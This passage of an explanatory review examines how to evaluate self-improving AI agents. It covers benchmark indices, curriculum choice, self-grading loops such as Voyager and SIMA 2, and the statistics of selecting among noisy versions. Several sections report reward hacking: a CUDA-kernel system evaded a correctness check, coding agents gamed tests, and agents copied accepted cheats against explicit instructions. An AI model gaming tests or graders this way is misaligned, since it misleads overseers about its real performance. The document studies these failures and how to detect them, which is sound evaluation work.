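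An agent that rises from 0.50 to 0.75, with a reference score of 1.0, has closed half the gap, so its index is 50%. The index makes it easier to compare games with different scoring rules, but it becomes unstable when the old score is close to the reference, because it divides by the gap between them.

AHE's replay result on MC is a good example. Its score fell from 0.903 to 0.728, and with a reference of about 1.0 the index is

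(0.728 − 0.903) / (1.0 − 0.903) = −0.175 / 0.097 ≈ −180%.

The published figure for AHE is −179.4%. The same drop of 0.175 would have given −35% if AHE had started at 0.500. On the same game, ACE lost more than half its score, falling from 0.162 to 0.077, but its index is only −10.1% because it started far below the reference.

The largest fall in these results was AHE's drop from 1.000 to 0.600 on harder MC tasks. It has no index because AHE's old score already equalled the reference, which would mean dividing by zero. Averaging the index across games would therefore leave out this failure while giving great weight to the −179.4%. Xu and colleagues also report the old and new scores, which are safer to rely on.

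An index of 100% doesn't mean that an agent has mastered a game. On Farm, the raw score is the agent's profit divided by that of a simple search program, which several agents beat. The published percentages imply that 100% on new Farm instances corresponds to a raw score of 1.179, which was HyperAgents' own final score. HyperAgents' index there is therefore 100% because its score was compared with itself, and a better method could lower the existing agents' percentages even if their performance stayed the same.

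MC and Astray are each tested on only five fixed tasks from a public evaluation set, so a single task going from full marks to zero changes the average by 0.2. After practising MC, HyperAgents scored 0.2 lower on Astray, which gives an index of −33.3% but could be the result of one bad attempt. For the generated games, the benchmark rejects duplicate task descriptions, but each description includes its seed, so two seeds that produce the same game can both be accepted.

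### Agent Plasticity

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, October 2026) followed agents through many rounds of learning instead of comparing only the beginning and the end. The model's weights stayed fixed here too. After each round of training games, the agent studied its results and revised a store of programs, strategies and notes. It began every game with only this store as memory.

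In the main chess experiment, each of 20 rounds used 16 training games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at skill levels 1 to 8. At every stage, the researchers also ran 12 held-out games at levels 3 to 8 and another 12 at level 12. The agent never learned from the held-out games, but it met all the level 3 to 8 opponents in training, so the held-out games at those levels are new instances of the same task. The level 12 games are harder instances, although Singh and colleagues call them "out-of-distribution".

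A win counts as 100%, a draw as 50% and a loss as 0%. Later chess scores below are averages over the last five stages.

| Agent's model | Held-out games | Before learning | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Chess, levels 3–8 | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Chess, levels 3–8 | 25.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Chess, levels 3–8 | near 0% | 36.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Go, familiar opponents | 20% | 80% |
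| Claude Fable 5 | Go, stronger opponent | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hex, familiar opponents | 40% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hex, stronger opponent | 28.1% | 78.1% |

These gains are substantial but not universal. Several models barely improved at chess, and a few got worse. Claude Opus 4.8 improved at Hex, a board game about connecting two sides, but its Go score fell from 40% to between 10% and 25%. Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent, though the Hex result above was an exception.

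A score from 12 games is also imprecise. If an agent wins half its games on average, its score over 12 games will typically vary by about 14 percentage points by chance. Averaging the last five stages reduces this variation to about 6 points for the later scores, but each starting score still comes from 12 games.

Claude Fable 5's improvement at chess shows how existing knowledge and experience can combine. In one run, the agent wrote its own chess engine, a program that looks ahead to choose moves, then repaired it after specific mistakes. After throwing away winning positions, for example, the agent changed how the engine handled repeated positions, which can lead to a draw. The model very probably knew how chess engines work from its training data. The repairs are better evidence of learning from experience, because the agent made them in response to its own games.

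The researchers also ran NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, for 40 rounds, with ten fresh games at each stage. Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000, while most other models' scores changed little or fell. Fresh games prevent an agent from memorising the test, but they make stages harder to compare because one set of games may be easier than another. Models can still be compared with each other, since they all played the same games at each stage.

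"Plasticity" is the gain in held-out score divided by the cost of learning. Across the three board games, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 percentage points per $1,000 by the time its improvement had nearly levelled off, compared with 57 for Claude Fable 5, which reached the higher final score. The rate can exceed 100 points because learning cost much less than $1,000. Plasticity depends on AI companies' prices, and it measures the rate of learning within a game. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether what an agent learned in one game helped in another.

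### Repairing failures without generalising

A second October 2026 study, *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found much less transfer, even to new tasks in the same environment. The agents received only tasks they had already failed three times. They could learn only from further failures, and were not told whether an attempt had succeeded or what the right answer was.

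The study covered ten language models, three methods of self-improvement and four environments: a simulated household, customer service, website navigation and online shopping. After each revision, the researchers measured how the agent did when it retried the tasks it had just failed. They also tested it at intervals, with learning switched off, on fixed sets of held-out tasks, which ranged from 27 tasks for one website to 134 for the household.

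Agents often repaired some of their failures without getting better at new tasks. On a Reddit-like website, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 11.1% of its failed tasks on the retry, but its success on held-out tasks fell from 15 of 27 to 13 of 27 (55.56% to 48.15%). In online shopping, GPT-5.6 Sol's average held-out score fell from 31.06% to 23.79%. Some agents did improve. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, rose from 21.64% to 32.18% on the same shopping tasks with a different method. Extending the household experiment to 800 tasks didn't produce lasting gains.

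Some of the repairs may have been luck. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 66% chance of failing it four times in a row, and then a 10% chance of solving it on the next attempt without having learned anything. Retry rates on the websites ranged from 3.5% to 15.4%, so they need to be compared with the rate for an agent that retries with no stored lessons. Zhao and colleagues made this comparison in five of their set-ups.

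Many of the stored lessons were wrong. In one household task, an agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of time looking for the lamp. It then recorded its exhaustive search as a success, along with the advice to finish searching one kind of container before trying another.

Bad lessons were only part of the problem. When the researchers kept only lessons that people had checked, the agents repaired more of their old failures in all five set-ups. But in four of the five, they did no better on held-out tasks than agents with no lessons. Many correct lessons were too specific to the task that had produced them. Letting agents learn from successful attempts helped much more than telling them their scores or giving them extra time to investigate a failure.

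This may explain why the three studies seem to disagree. Xu and colleagues gave their agents scores and let them learn from successes, and Singh and colleagues had a strong chess program assess every training move. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents none of this. They also retried failed tasks immediately after a revision, whereas the replays in SelfImprove-Bench came after the agent had revised itself for other tasks and had more chance to lose what it had learned.

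### Which levels should a curriculum favour?

Developers of curriculum-generating agents face a related choice, because they have to decide which generated levels to train on as well as which to test on. Many methods favour levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own:

regret = best possible score − agent's average score.

If the best possible score on a maze is 0.9 and the agent averages 0.5, its regret is 0.4. The agent's regret on an impossible maze is zero, because even a perfect agent would score zero. In principle, choosing levels with high regret steers training towards those on which the agent can still improve.

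Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible score, which is rarely practical, so developers estimate it. MaxMC, a common estimate, subtracts the score the agent's network predicts from the agent's best score so far on the level. Another, positive value loss, averages how much better than predicted the agent's attempts went, ignoring the moments when they went worse.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) tested these estimates in JaxNav, a simulation of wheeled robots that navigate by laser. The test used 2,500 levels, with the robot's success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The estimates did not reliably identify the levels on which the robot could learn most. MaxMC rose slightly with the robot's success rate, and positive value loss often gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels from which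 they could learn little more.

MaxMC can underestimate regret because it depends on the agent's best score so far. If the agent has never solved a solvable maze, that score is zero, so MaxMC is low even though the true regret is high. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the main cause of the mismatch is the network's poor predictions, since a robot that sees little of its surroundings can't easily tell how well it is doing.

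They proposed choosing levels by learnability instead:

learnability = p(1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. The first factor is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.09 at success rates of 10% and 90%, and to zero at 0% and 100%. Their method tries the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 most learnable, and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels before repeating the process.

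The most important comparison was with agents that trained only on random levels. With several robots in the same arena, the established regret-based methods did no better than this baseline, while the learnability method beat them all. Adaptive curricula can help, since adaptive task selection clearly beat random sampling in XLand. But the multi-robot result shows that developers can't assume a curriculum helps, and that training on random levels from the same generator is an essential control.

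### Hand-made levels and worst cases

Developers often test such agents on a few hand-designed levels. These can include situations that matter to people or that a generator would rarely produce, such as the chasm that trapped the XLand agent. But the choice of levels is arbitrary, and a dozen are too few to estimate how often an agent will fail. An average over thousands of random levels, though, can hide a few on which the agent always fails if many of the others are easy.

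Rutherford and colleagues therefore tested each agent on the levels it found hardest:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels that are possible to solve.
2. Run the agent ten times on each.
3. Select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates, for example the worst 1%.
4. Run the agent again on those levels, and report only the new results.

The second test is necessary because some levels will look hard only because the agent was unlucky. Suppose an agent solves every level 80% of the time. With ten attempts per level, the worst 100 of the 10,000 levels would show an average success rate of about 43%, even though none is harder than any other. If the agent tried those 100 levels again, it would average about 80%. Without the second test, the evaluators would report a serious weakness that did not exist.

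The new results can still slightly overstate the agent's performance on its hardest levels, because some levels where it did badly by chance will have taken the place of truly harder ones.

The choice of test changed the conclusions. In mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-made levels, but the learnability method did clearly better on the worst cases. With a single robot in JaxNav, all the methods performed similarly on average over the whole set of levels and differed only on the harder ones.

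This kind of test would also detect the corner-seeking mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of 10,000 mazes, the mouse will fail in about 100 of them, and its success rate on the worst 1% will be close to zero despite an average of 99%. But if only one maze in 100,000 has its cheese elsewhere, there is a 90% chance that the sample will include none. A worst-case test also covers only the levels the generator produces, so it works best alongside hand-made levels and new games.

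### The defence of regret

Rutherford and colleagues' own results support the theory behind regret; the problem was in how regret was estimated. When they gave the single-robot system nearly exact regret, by considering only solvable levels and favouring those with the most failures, it did as well as the learnability method on both kinds of test.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) provides further support from mazes simple enough to calculate regret exactly. Its training method did much better than all the others on the worst-case test when it used exact regret. In a harder environment, where regret could only be estimated, the method beat earlier ones only when it used learnability.

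Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, tried to improve the estimates by adding measures of how badly a network predicts what will happen next and how much training on one level helps with others. After equal numbers of training updates, their agents solved 22% more held-out mazes, in relative terms, than agents trained with ACCEL, and training took only 6% longer. The main maze test used 12 selected mazes, so this result is weak evidence about worst cases.

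Abdel Sadek and colleagues defend regret for a different reason. A program that searches for high-regret mazes will put the cheese where the corner-seeking mouse never goes, because the mouse then falls far short of the best possible score. They prove that training which nearly minimises the worst possible regret prevents an agent from learning a wrong goal like this, if the program can generate the levels that expose the goal and the reward is correct on those levels. In their experiments, agents trained with existing regret-based methods learned the wrong goal less often than agents trained on random levels, but still sometimes learned it.

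*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises learnability for giving a score of zero to every level that the agent cannot yet solve, including levels that are difficult but possible. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, agree that the common regret estimates favour levels with high success rates, and propose one based on moments when an attempt goes worse than expected. It outperformed the older estimates, but they also set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved, to avoid training on impossible ones. The worst-case test avoids this problem because Rutherford and colleagues don't rely on the agent's success to check whether a level is possible.

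## What is a result worth when the same model sets the tasks and grades them?

In a maze, a simple program can check whether the agent has reached its goal. Most commercial games and most real jobs have no such check, and nobody can write one in advance for a task that a program has yet to invent. Developers therefore often use a language model as the grader. The model proposes a task, an agent built on the same model or a closely related one attempts it, and the model grades the attempt. The agent stores or trains on the attempts that scored well, and the loop repeats.

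When the same model sets the tasks and grades them, a score may rise because the agent is improving or because the tasks are getting easier. An agent that completes 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones averages 55% on an equal mix of the two. If the model starts proposing easy tasks nine times out of ten, the average rises to 83%, even though the agent has not improved.

Lenient grading has a similar effect. Suppose an agent really completes 30% of its tasks, and the grader passes 95% of the successes and 20% of the failures. The measured success rate is

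0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 42.5%.

About a third of the attempts the grader passed were failures, and the agent now trains on them. If this training makes its failures harder to detect, so that the grader passes 60% of them, the measured success rate rises to 70.5% while the true rate stays at 30%.

A model is also likely to miss its own mistakes. If it has learned something false about a game, the same error can affect the task, the attempt and the grade. Adding graders of the same kind may not help. If three graders each pass 20% of failures, a majority vote will pass only about 10% when their errors are independent, but still 20% when the same attempts fool all three.

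### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an early version of this loop, *Voyager*, in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft better tools. GPT-4 proposed each task from a description of the agent's surroundings, possessions, and past successes and failures. The researchers told it to aim for diverse discoveries but added that the next task "should not be too hard". GPT-4 then wrote a program for the task and revised it using error messages and feedback from the game. A separate GPT-4 critic decided whether the agent had succeeded. If so, the program went into a skill library for later use. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

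Voyager's main result does not depend on the critic, because the researchers counted the different items the agent obtained. It obtained 63 in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other methods they tried. A lenient critic could let broken programs fill the library, but that would not add items to the agent's inventory. The comparison favours Voyager somewhat, because the researchers had to adapt the other methods from text tasks.

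Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. With a random curriculum, the agent found 93% fewer items, partly because it met tasks before it had the materials for them. Without the critic, it found 73% fewer. Self-set tasks and self-grading can therefore be very useful for learning. But the second experiment compares an imperfect critic with no critic, so it doesn't measure how often the critic was wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the critic sometimes missed a success, for example when it didn't count spider string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider. The task setter also occasionally set tasks that required a copper sword, which did not exist in the game.

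The evidence for the skill library is weaker. The researchers put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks, three times each. It completed all 12 attempts. Without the library it completed 11, but needed 26 to 36 rounds on average instead of 18 to 21. The library therefore mostly saved time on tasks that GPT-4 could nearly always do with the rest of the loop. The version without the library never made a diamond tool, but the full system made one in only one of three long runs, so the difference could easily be chance.

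Newer systems have replaced Voyager but kept much of its design. *VoyagerVision* (2025) has the same task setter, program writer and critic, and adds image input, which Voyager lacked. The Decoder's *Deepmind’s latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* compares SIMA 2 to Voyager. SIMA 2 sees only the screen, plays with a virtual keyboard and mouse, and learns by changing its weights.

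### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, is a small Gemini model trained further on recordings of people playing games, then on tasks that programs could check. This training greatly improved the model's performance. According to the SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025), the same small model without it completed only 3.2% of the automatically graded tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

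SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in the games it had trained on, compared with 31% for its predecessor, SIMA 1, and 71% for people. The human figure understates what people can do without time limits, which were as short as three seconds on some tasks. People or purpose-built programs graded these tests, so the scores do not rely on self-grading.

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* announcement (2025) calls the agent a significant step towards AGI. It includes pairs of videos in which SIMA 1 struggles and SIMA 2 succeeds in games that neither had trained on. The games are ASKA, a Viking survival game in which the agent has to find a campfire, and MineDojo, a set of Minecraft tasks.

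These videos show successful attempts, but most attempts failed. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both ASKA and MineDojo, and the SIMA Team describes it as approaching the level of people playing for the first time. On their first attempts, people completed about 32% of a set of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of a set of 16 MineDojo tasks, so SIMA 2's success rate was above 10% in both games but probably below these human rates. The Decoder reported success rates of 45 to 75%, which do not fit the SIMA Team's description.

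Even so, these are real successes in unfamiliar games, graded by programs. Julian Togelius, in comments relayed by NYU, calls playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode". But the comparison with people is rough. The human players had never played these games, whereas Gemini had very probably learned a lot about Minecraft from its training data. ASKA is the better test in this respect because it came out only in June 2024. People and agents also failed for different reasons, with people more often running out of time and agents exploring badly.

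One widely quotable result is that SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 MineDojo task types. Each type had 15 seeds, but the SIMA Team does not define how many successes count as completing a type. If one success in 15 attempts was enough, an agent that succeeded only 5% of the time would complete a type with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%.

That agent would complete 27 of the 50 types on average. SIMA 2 must have had a higher average success rate than that agent, since its overall rate was above 10%. But SIMA 2 is very unlikely to have succeeded in most of its attempts at each of the 26 types. That would take at least 8 successes in 15 attempts for each type, or 208 in 750 attempts overall, which is 28%. At an overall rate of 13%, for example, the 26 types would average fewer than four successes each.

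### The self-improvement experiments

SIMA 2's developers then let it practise without further human demonstrations. Their loop has four steps.

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, receives the current scene and gives SIMA 2 an instruction that it is likely to be able to carry out.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model, the reward model, scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it took unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
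4. The attempt and its score join a bank of experience, which the developers use to train the next version.

People still had some influence on the grades, because the developers adjusted the reward model's prompt until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of attempts. This is a sensible start, but it does not show that the grades stayed accurate after SIMA 2 had trained on them, since later versions may behave in ways absent from that set.

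The first experiment used a fixed set of ASKA tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, so the tasks could not get easier. At first, SIMA 2 scored 50 or more on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it reached that score on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

The Gemini reward model produced all these scores, including those for the human players. SIMA 2 had trained to raise this same score on these same tasks, while the people had simply played the game. If players lost points under the rubric for looking around on the way to the berries, the agent could learn to avoid this and outscore people without being better at the game. Much of the improvement was probably real, since the agent started from a low level and learned visibly new behaviour, such as extinguishing the campfire. But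 the reward model's scores are the only evidence that it surpassed experienced players.

A second experiment provides better evidence. This time the task setter invented the tasks and was prompted to focus on skills that help a player progress through ASKA. After training, people instructed the agent through the early stages of the game. The trained version got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. Whether an agent has built a shelter can be checked in the game without relying on Gemini's score. But the people giving instructions could also affect how far an agent got, and the SIMA Team does not state how many runs it made. If each agent had only one run, the difference could be partly luck.

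The developers could have run a stronger check by using their existing automatic ASKA test on the agent before and after self-improvement, with tasks not used in training. The test detected success mainly from text on the screen, and they had already used it to compare SIMA 1 with SIMA 2. People could also have rated a sample of the videos, as they did for the training games, where five people rated each video.

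### Generated worlds

The third experiment took place in worlds created by Genie 3, a model that generates video of a scene in response to the player's actions. It can turn a text description into a world that a user can explore in real time and that stays consistent for a few minutes (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025).

Google DeepMind first placed SIMA 2 in a variety of these worlds and watched it find its way to objects and places. The company describes the result as "an unprecedented level of adaptability", but the tests were qualitative and produced no success rate. They show that the agent can sometimes follow instructions in realistic-looking scenes it has never seen.

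In the self-improvement experiment, the developers trained SIMA 2 in generated cities and tested it in generated natural landscapes. Most tasks involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store or a red mushroom in the wild. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks.

The agent was tested in landscapes it had not trained in, so it is unlikely to have merely memorised particular scenes. But the same kind of Gemini reward model scored both the training and test tasks, so an agent that had learned to earn high scores in a city by looking purposeful could do the same in a forest. The experiment is therefore good evidence that higher Gemini scores carry over to new worlds, but weaker evidence that better navigation does.

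Results are difficult to judge in a generated world because it lacks three things that an ordinary game provides: fixed rules, a record of its state, and a true score. A game runs the same code each time an agent opens a door, while a world model predicts what opening the door should look like, and its prediction may vary. A game also records details such as the position of every mushroom. If a mushroom disappears from a generated world while the agent is looking the other way, there is no record to show whether the agent or the world went wrong. A program also can't calculate a true score without that record, so someone has to judge the video.

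World models are improving, but these problems remain. DeepMind released Genie 4 in October 2026, and The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that such worlds could train agents like SIMA, though details can still drift over longer simulations. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* says that a scene can stay consistent for up to two minutes, and that Gemini models can plan its events and check its frames. If developers combined this with SIMA 2's loop, Gemini models would help create the world as well as set the tasks, attempt them and grade the results, and many different-looking worlds could share the same mistakes.

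### The AI CUDA Engineer

A fixed grading program doesn't share a language model's errors, but it can have faults of its own. In February 2025, the company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write and repeatedly revise kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. A grading program checked each kernel's output and measured its speed. Sakana AI reported that the system translated more than 90% of operations successfully and made about 75% of them faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a popular software library. The claim that attracted the most attention, quoted in Import AI (2025), was that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster.

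Outsiders soon found problems. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) says the company then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

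Sakana responded well with a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), which reports fake speedups of 50 to 120 times and introduces a stricter benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions. On its page for the paper, Sakana now claims only that the kernels outperform PyTorch's in practical applications.

This kind of error can happen even when the developers are honest. A system that keeps the fastest of many kernels will also tend to keep those that exploit flaws in the timer or the correctness test. If five of 1,000 kernels are fakes with apparent speedups of 50 times, and no genuine kernel is more than three times faster than the original, the fakes take the top five places despite being only 0.5% of the total. A random check of 50 kernels has a 77% chance of missing all five, whereas checking the five fastest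 would find them all.

Later work has treated such checks as routine. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a new system with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel marked as correct. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. They did not rerun the kernels, so the comparison still relied on Sakana's own speed measurements.

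Reward hacking also occurs in widely used coding agents. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit cases in both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Sometimes an unexpected score exposes the problem. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model whose score on a software-repair benchmark rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The developers were suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not risen, and they found that the model had exploited a fault in the test. They might not have noticed the problem if the increase had been less surprising.

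### Cheating that spreads between agents

Self-improving agents often learn from stored work, their own or other agents', so a single cheat that passes a test can have lasting effects. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but agents could submit an honest program that failed, or stop and report the problem.

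Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In one experiment, teams shared a record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this difference might come from the problems, because agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the records of other agents. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

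A description of how the grader works can be enough to change what an agent tries to do. The agents behind the 44% figure had seen no cheating. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when told that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Among team agents that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer, also GPT-5.6 Luna, read the submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway, although nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected". The reviewer's result is encouraging for self-grading, because the model recognised cheats that other copies of it had committed. However, these cheats broke an explicit rule, and subtler errors may be harder to recognise.

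The effect also varied between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were much closer, at 39% and 32%. This is somewhat reassuring about agents that pass on written memories, but Vaid did not test what happens when accepted cheats enter a model's training data.

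The experiments used only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The study also relies on AI graders, because language models confirmed which submissions were cheats. That is less worrying than in SIMA 2's experiments, because a program first checked the code and test results, and the language models were not told which condition an agent had been in.

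### How to check the grader

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, because a warning from an honest agent worked much better before acceptance than after. Among agents that received a warning, 20% cheated when the record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat was already marked as accepted. For a self-improving agent, this means checking an attempt before it enters the memory or the training data.

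The check should come from something other than the model that produced the attempt. A game's own records are ideal, as with Voyager's item count. Without such records, a different company's model is likely to be a better grader than another copy of the agent's model, though it may have learned from much of the same text as the agent's model and share some of its errors. Numerical results can also be checked for plausibility, and *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, gives a guideline for doing this with claimed speedups.

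People can audit a random sample of the grades. In the earlier example, where a third of the passes were really failures, a sample of 20 passes would almost certainly expose the problem. Rarer errors need larger samples. If 2% of passes are wrong, auditors need to examine about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They should also examine some failures, which lets them correct the score:

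true success rate = pass rate × share of passes that are correct + fail rate × share of fails that are really successes.

With the earlier numbers, this gives 0.425 × 0.67 + 0.575 × 0.026 ≈ 30%, the true rate. The auditors should not know which version of the agent made each attempt. They also need to repeat the audit as training continues. In the same example, false passes grow from 33% to 60% of all passes once the agent has become better at making failed attempts look successful, and an audit done only at the start would miss this. A random sample can also miss rare but extreme cheats, so auditors should look at the highest-scoring attempts as well.

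The final score should come from tests that the agent never sees and that don't influence its training. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses this design across thousands of runs, with real tasks that the researchers withhold from the agents. AIDE², a self-improving system, also has separate public and private scores. If the visible score rises while the hidden one stays flat or falls, the agent may be exploiting the visible test or may have learned something too specific to it. Researchers can usually tell which by reading a sample of its attempts.

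## How can one tell whether self-improvement caused the gain?

A trustworthy grader can show that an agent's score went up, but not why. An agent may rewrite its own code for a week and then score much better for reasons that have little to do with the rewriting. At least five other causes can produce the same gain, and each needs its own control.

| Other cause | Control | Result if this cause explains the gain |
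|---|---|---|
| A stronger underlying model | Run the first and last versions of the agent with the same model | Both versions score about the same |
| More compute or more attempts | Let the unchanged agent spend the same total budget on repeated attempts | It does as well as the changed agent |
| A poor starting harness | Fix the start's most obvious fault by hand, and compare the final agent with a good human-built one | The repaired start catches up, and the final agent is no better than the human-built one |
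| Human edits | Log every intervention and repeat the run without them | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| Picking the best of many noisy scores | Grade the winner again on new data | Its score falls back towards the start |

Curriculum-generating agents also need a comparison with training on random levels from the same generator.

In a commercial system, a model upgrade is the easiest cause of a gain to overlook, because developers often upgrade the model and the harness together. Suppose an agent's score rises from 30% to 55% over a year in which both changed. If the old harness scores 50% with the new model, and the new harness scores 35% with the old model, then the new model accounts for about 20 of the 25 points.

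Human edits are hard to separate out afterwards, as with Lenat's share of the credit for Eurisko's fleets.

A weak starting agent can make almost any self-improvement method look good. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a reported gain a single instruction could explain. They studied methods that keep an agent's model fixed and repeatedly revise its prompts, stored skills, memory or harness. In 27 combinations of model and benchmark with reported gains above 3 percentage points, they added to the original agent only the instruction that seemed most responsible for the gain. That one sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

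Most of these sentences raised the score by matching the agent's output to what the grader accepted, for example by telling the agent to use the only answer format that earned credit. When Zeng and colleagues repaired the graders, the median gain of the fully evolved agents fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The methods did raise the original score, but usually by exploiting a quirk of the test that a person could have fixed with one line.

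### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose a system produces 100 versions of an agent, and every version has a true score of 0.70. The grading is noisy, because agents behave differently each time they attempt a task, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. The expected score of the best-looking version is

expected best score = true score + m × standard deviation of the error,

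where m depends only on the number of versions. It is about 1.54 for 10 versions, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With 100 versions, the expected best score is 0.70 + 2.51 × 0.02 ≈ 0.75. The developers would see a gain of five points although no version was better than any other.

The winner's score is too high because the developers chose that version for its high score. If they grade it again, its expected score is 0.70, because the new attempts are no more likely to be lucky than unlucky. The new grading should use new tasks as well as new attempts. Repeating the old tasks removes the luck of individual attempts, but the version may also have won because those tasks happened to suit it. The developers should also regrade the starting agent, since its original score may have been low by bad luck.

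Usually some versions really are better than others. If the true scores vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest-scoring of the 100 versions will show a score of about 0.756 but have a true score of only about 0.711. The real share of the apparent gain is the variance of the true scores divided by the total variance, here 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.02²), or 20%.

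Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in real agents. They had a program write 100 candidate skills as text instructions and tried each one 16 times on ten new command-line tasks. The estimated success rate was 49.2% with a single random skill and 61.8% with the best of the 100 for each task. But about nine of those 12.6 percentage points would have appeared even if all the skills had been equally good, so the real advantage was a little over three points.

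Useful skills therefore existed, but the usual selection methods could not find them. In a related test, choosing between two skills by which did better in a single attempt picked the better skill 49.7% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Language models that judged the attempts were no more accurate. An agent that accepts changes this way can keep reaching new high scores without improving.

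In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), an agent edited its own code for 15 rounds. Its score on 50 software-repair tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53% in round 14, but the curve was noisy, and the score in round 13 was 27%. A score near 50% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so the drop to 27% probably reflects a harmful edit as well as bad luck. The score averaged about 45% over the last seven rounds, far above the start, so the agent very likely improved, but the peak probably overstates by how much.

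Comparisons between methods have the same weakness. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on such systems and found a median lead of 3.4 points over the strongest competitor. Only six of the results were averages of more than one run, and none included a variance estimate. Researchers would need about 23 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3.4-point lead on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

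Some developers now retest promising versions during the search. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce system that first tries each new version three times per task on part of Terminal-Bench. The system builds on a version only if it also passes a test with five attempts per task on the whole set. This greatly reduces the effect of lucky attempts, but the final score of 83.2%, up 7.7 points, still comes from the tasks that guided the search. The researchers also evolved an agent on 94 tasks from another collection and tested it once on each of 41 others. It solved 68.3% of them, a gain of 7.3 points, or three tasks.

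### The Darwin Gödel Machine

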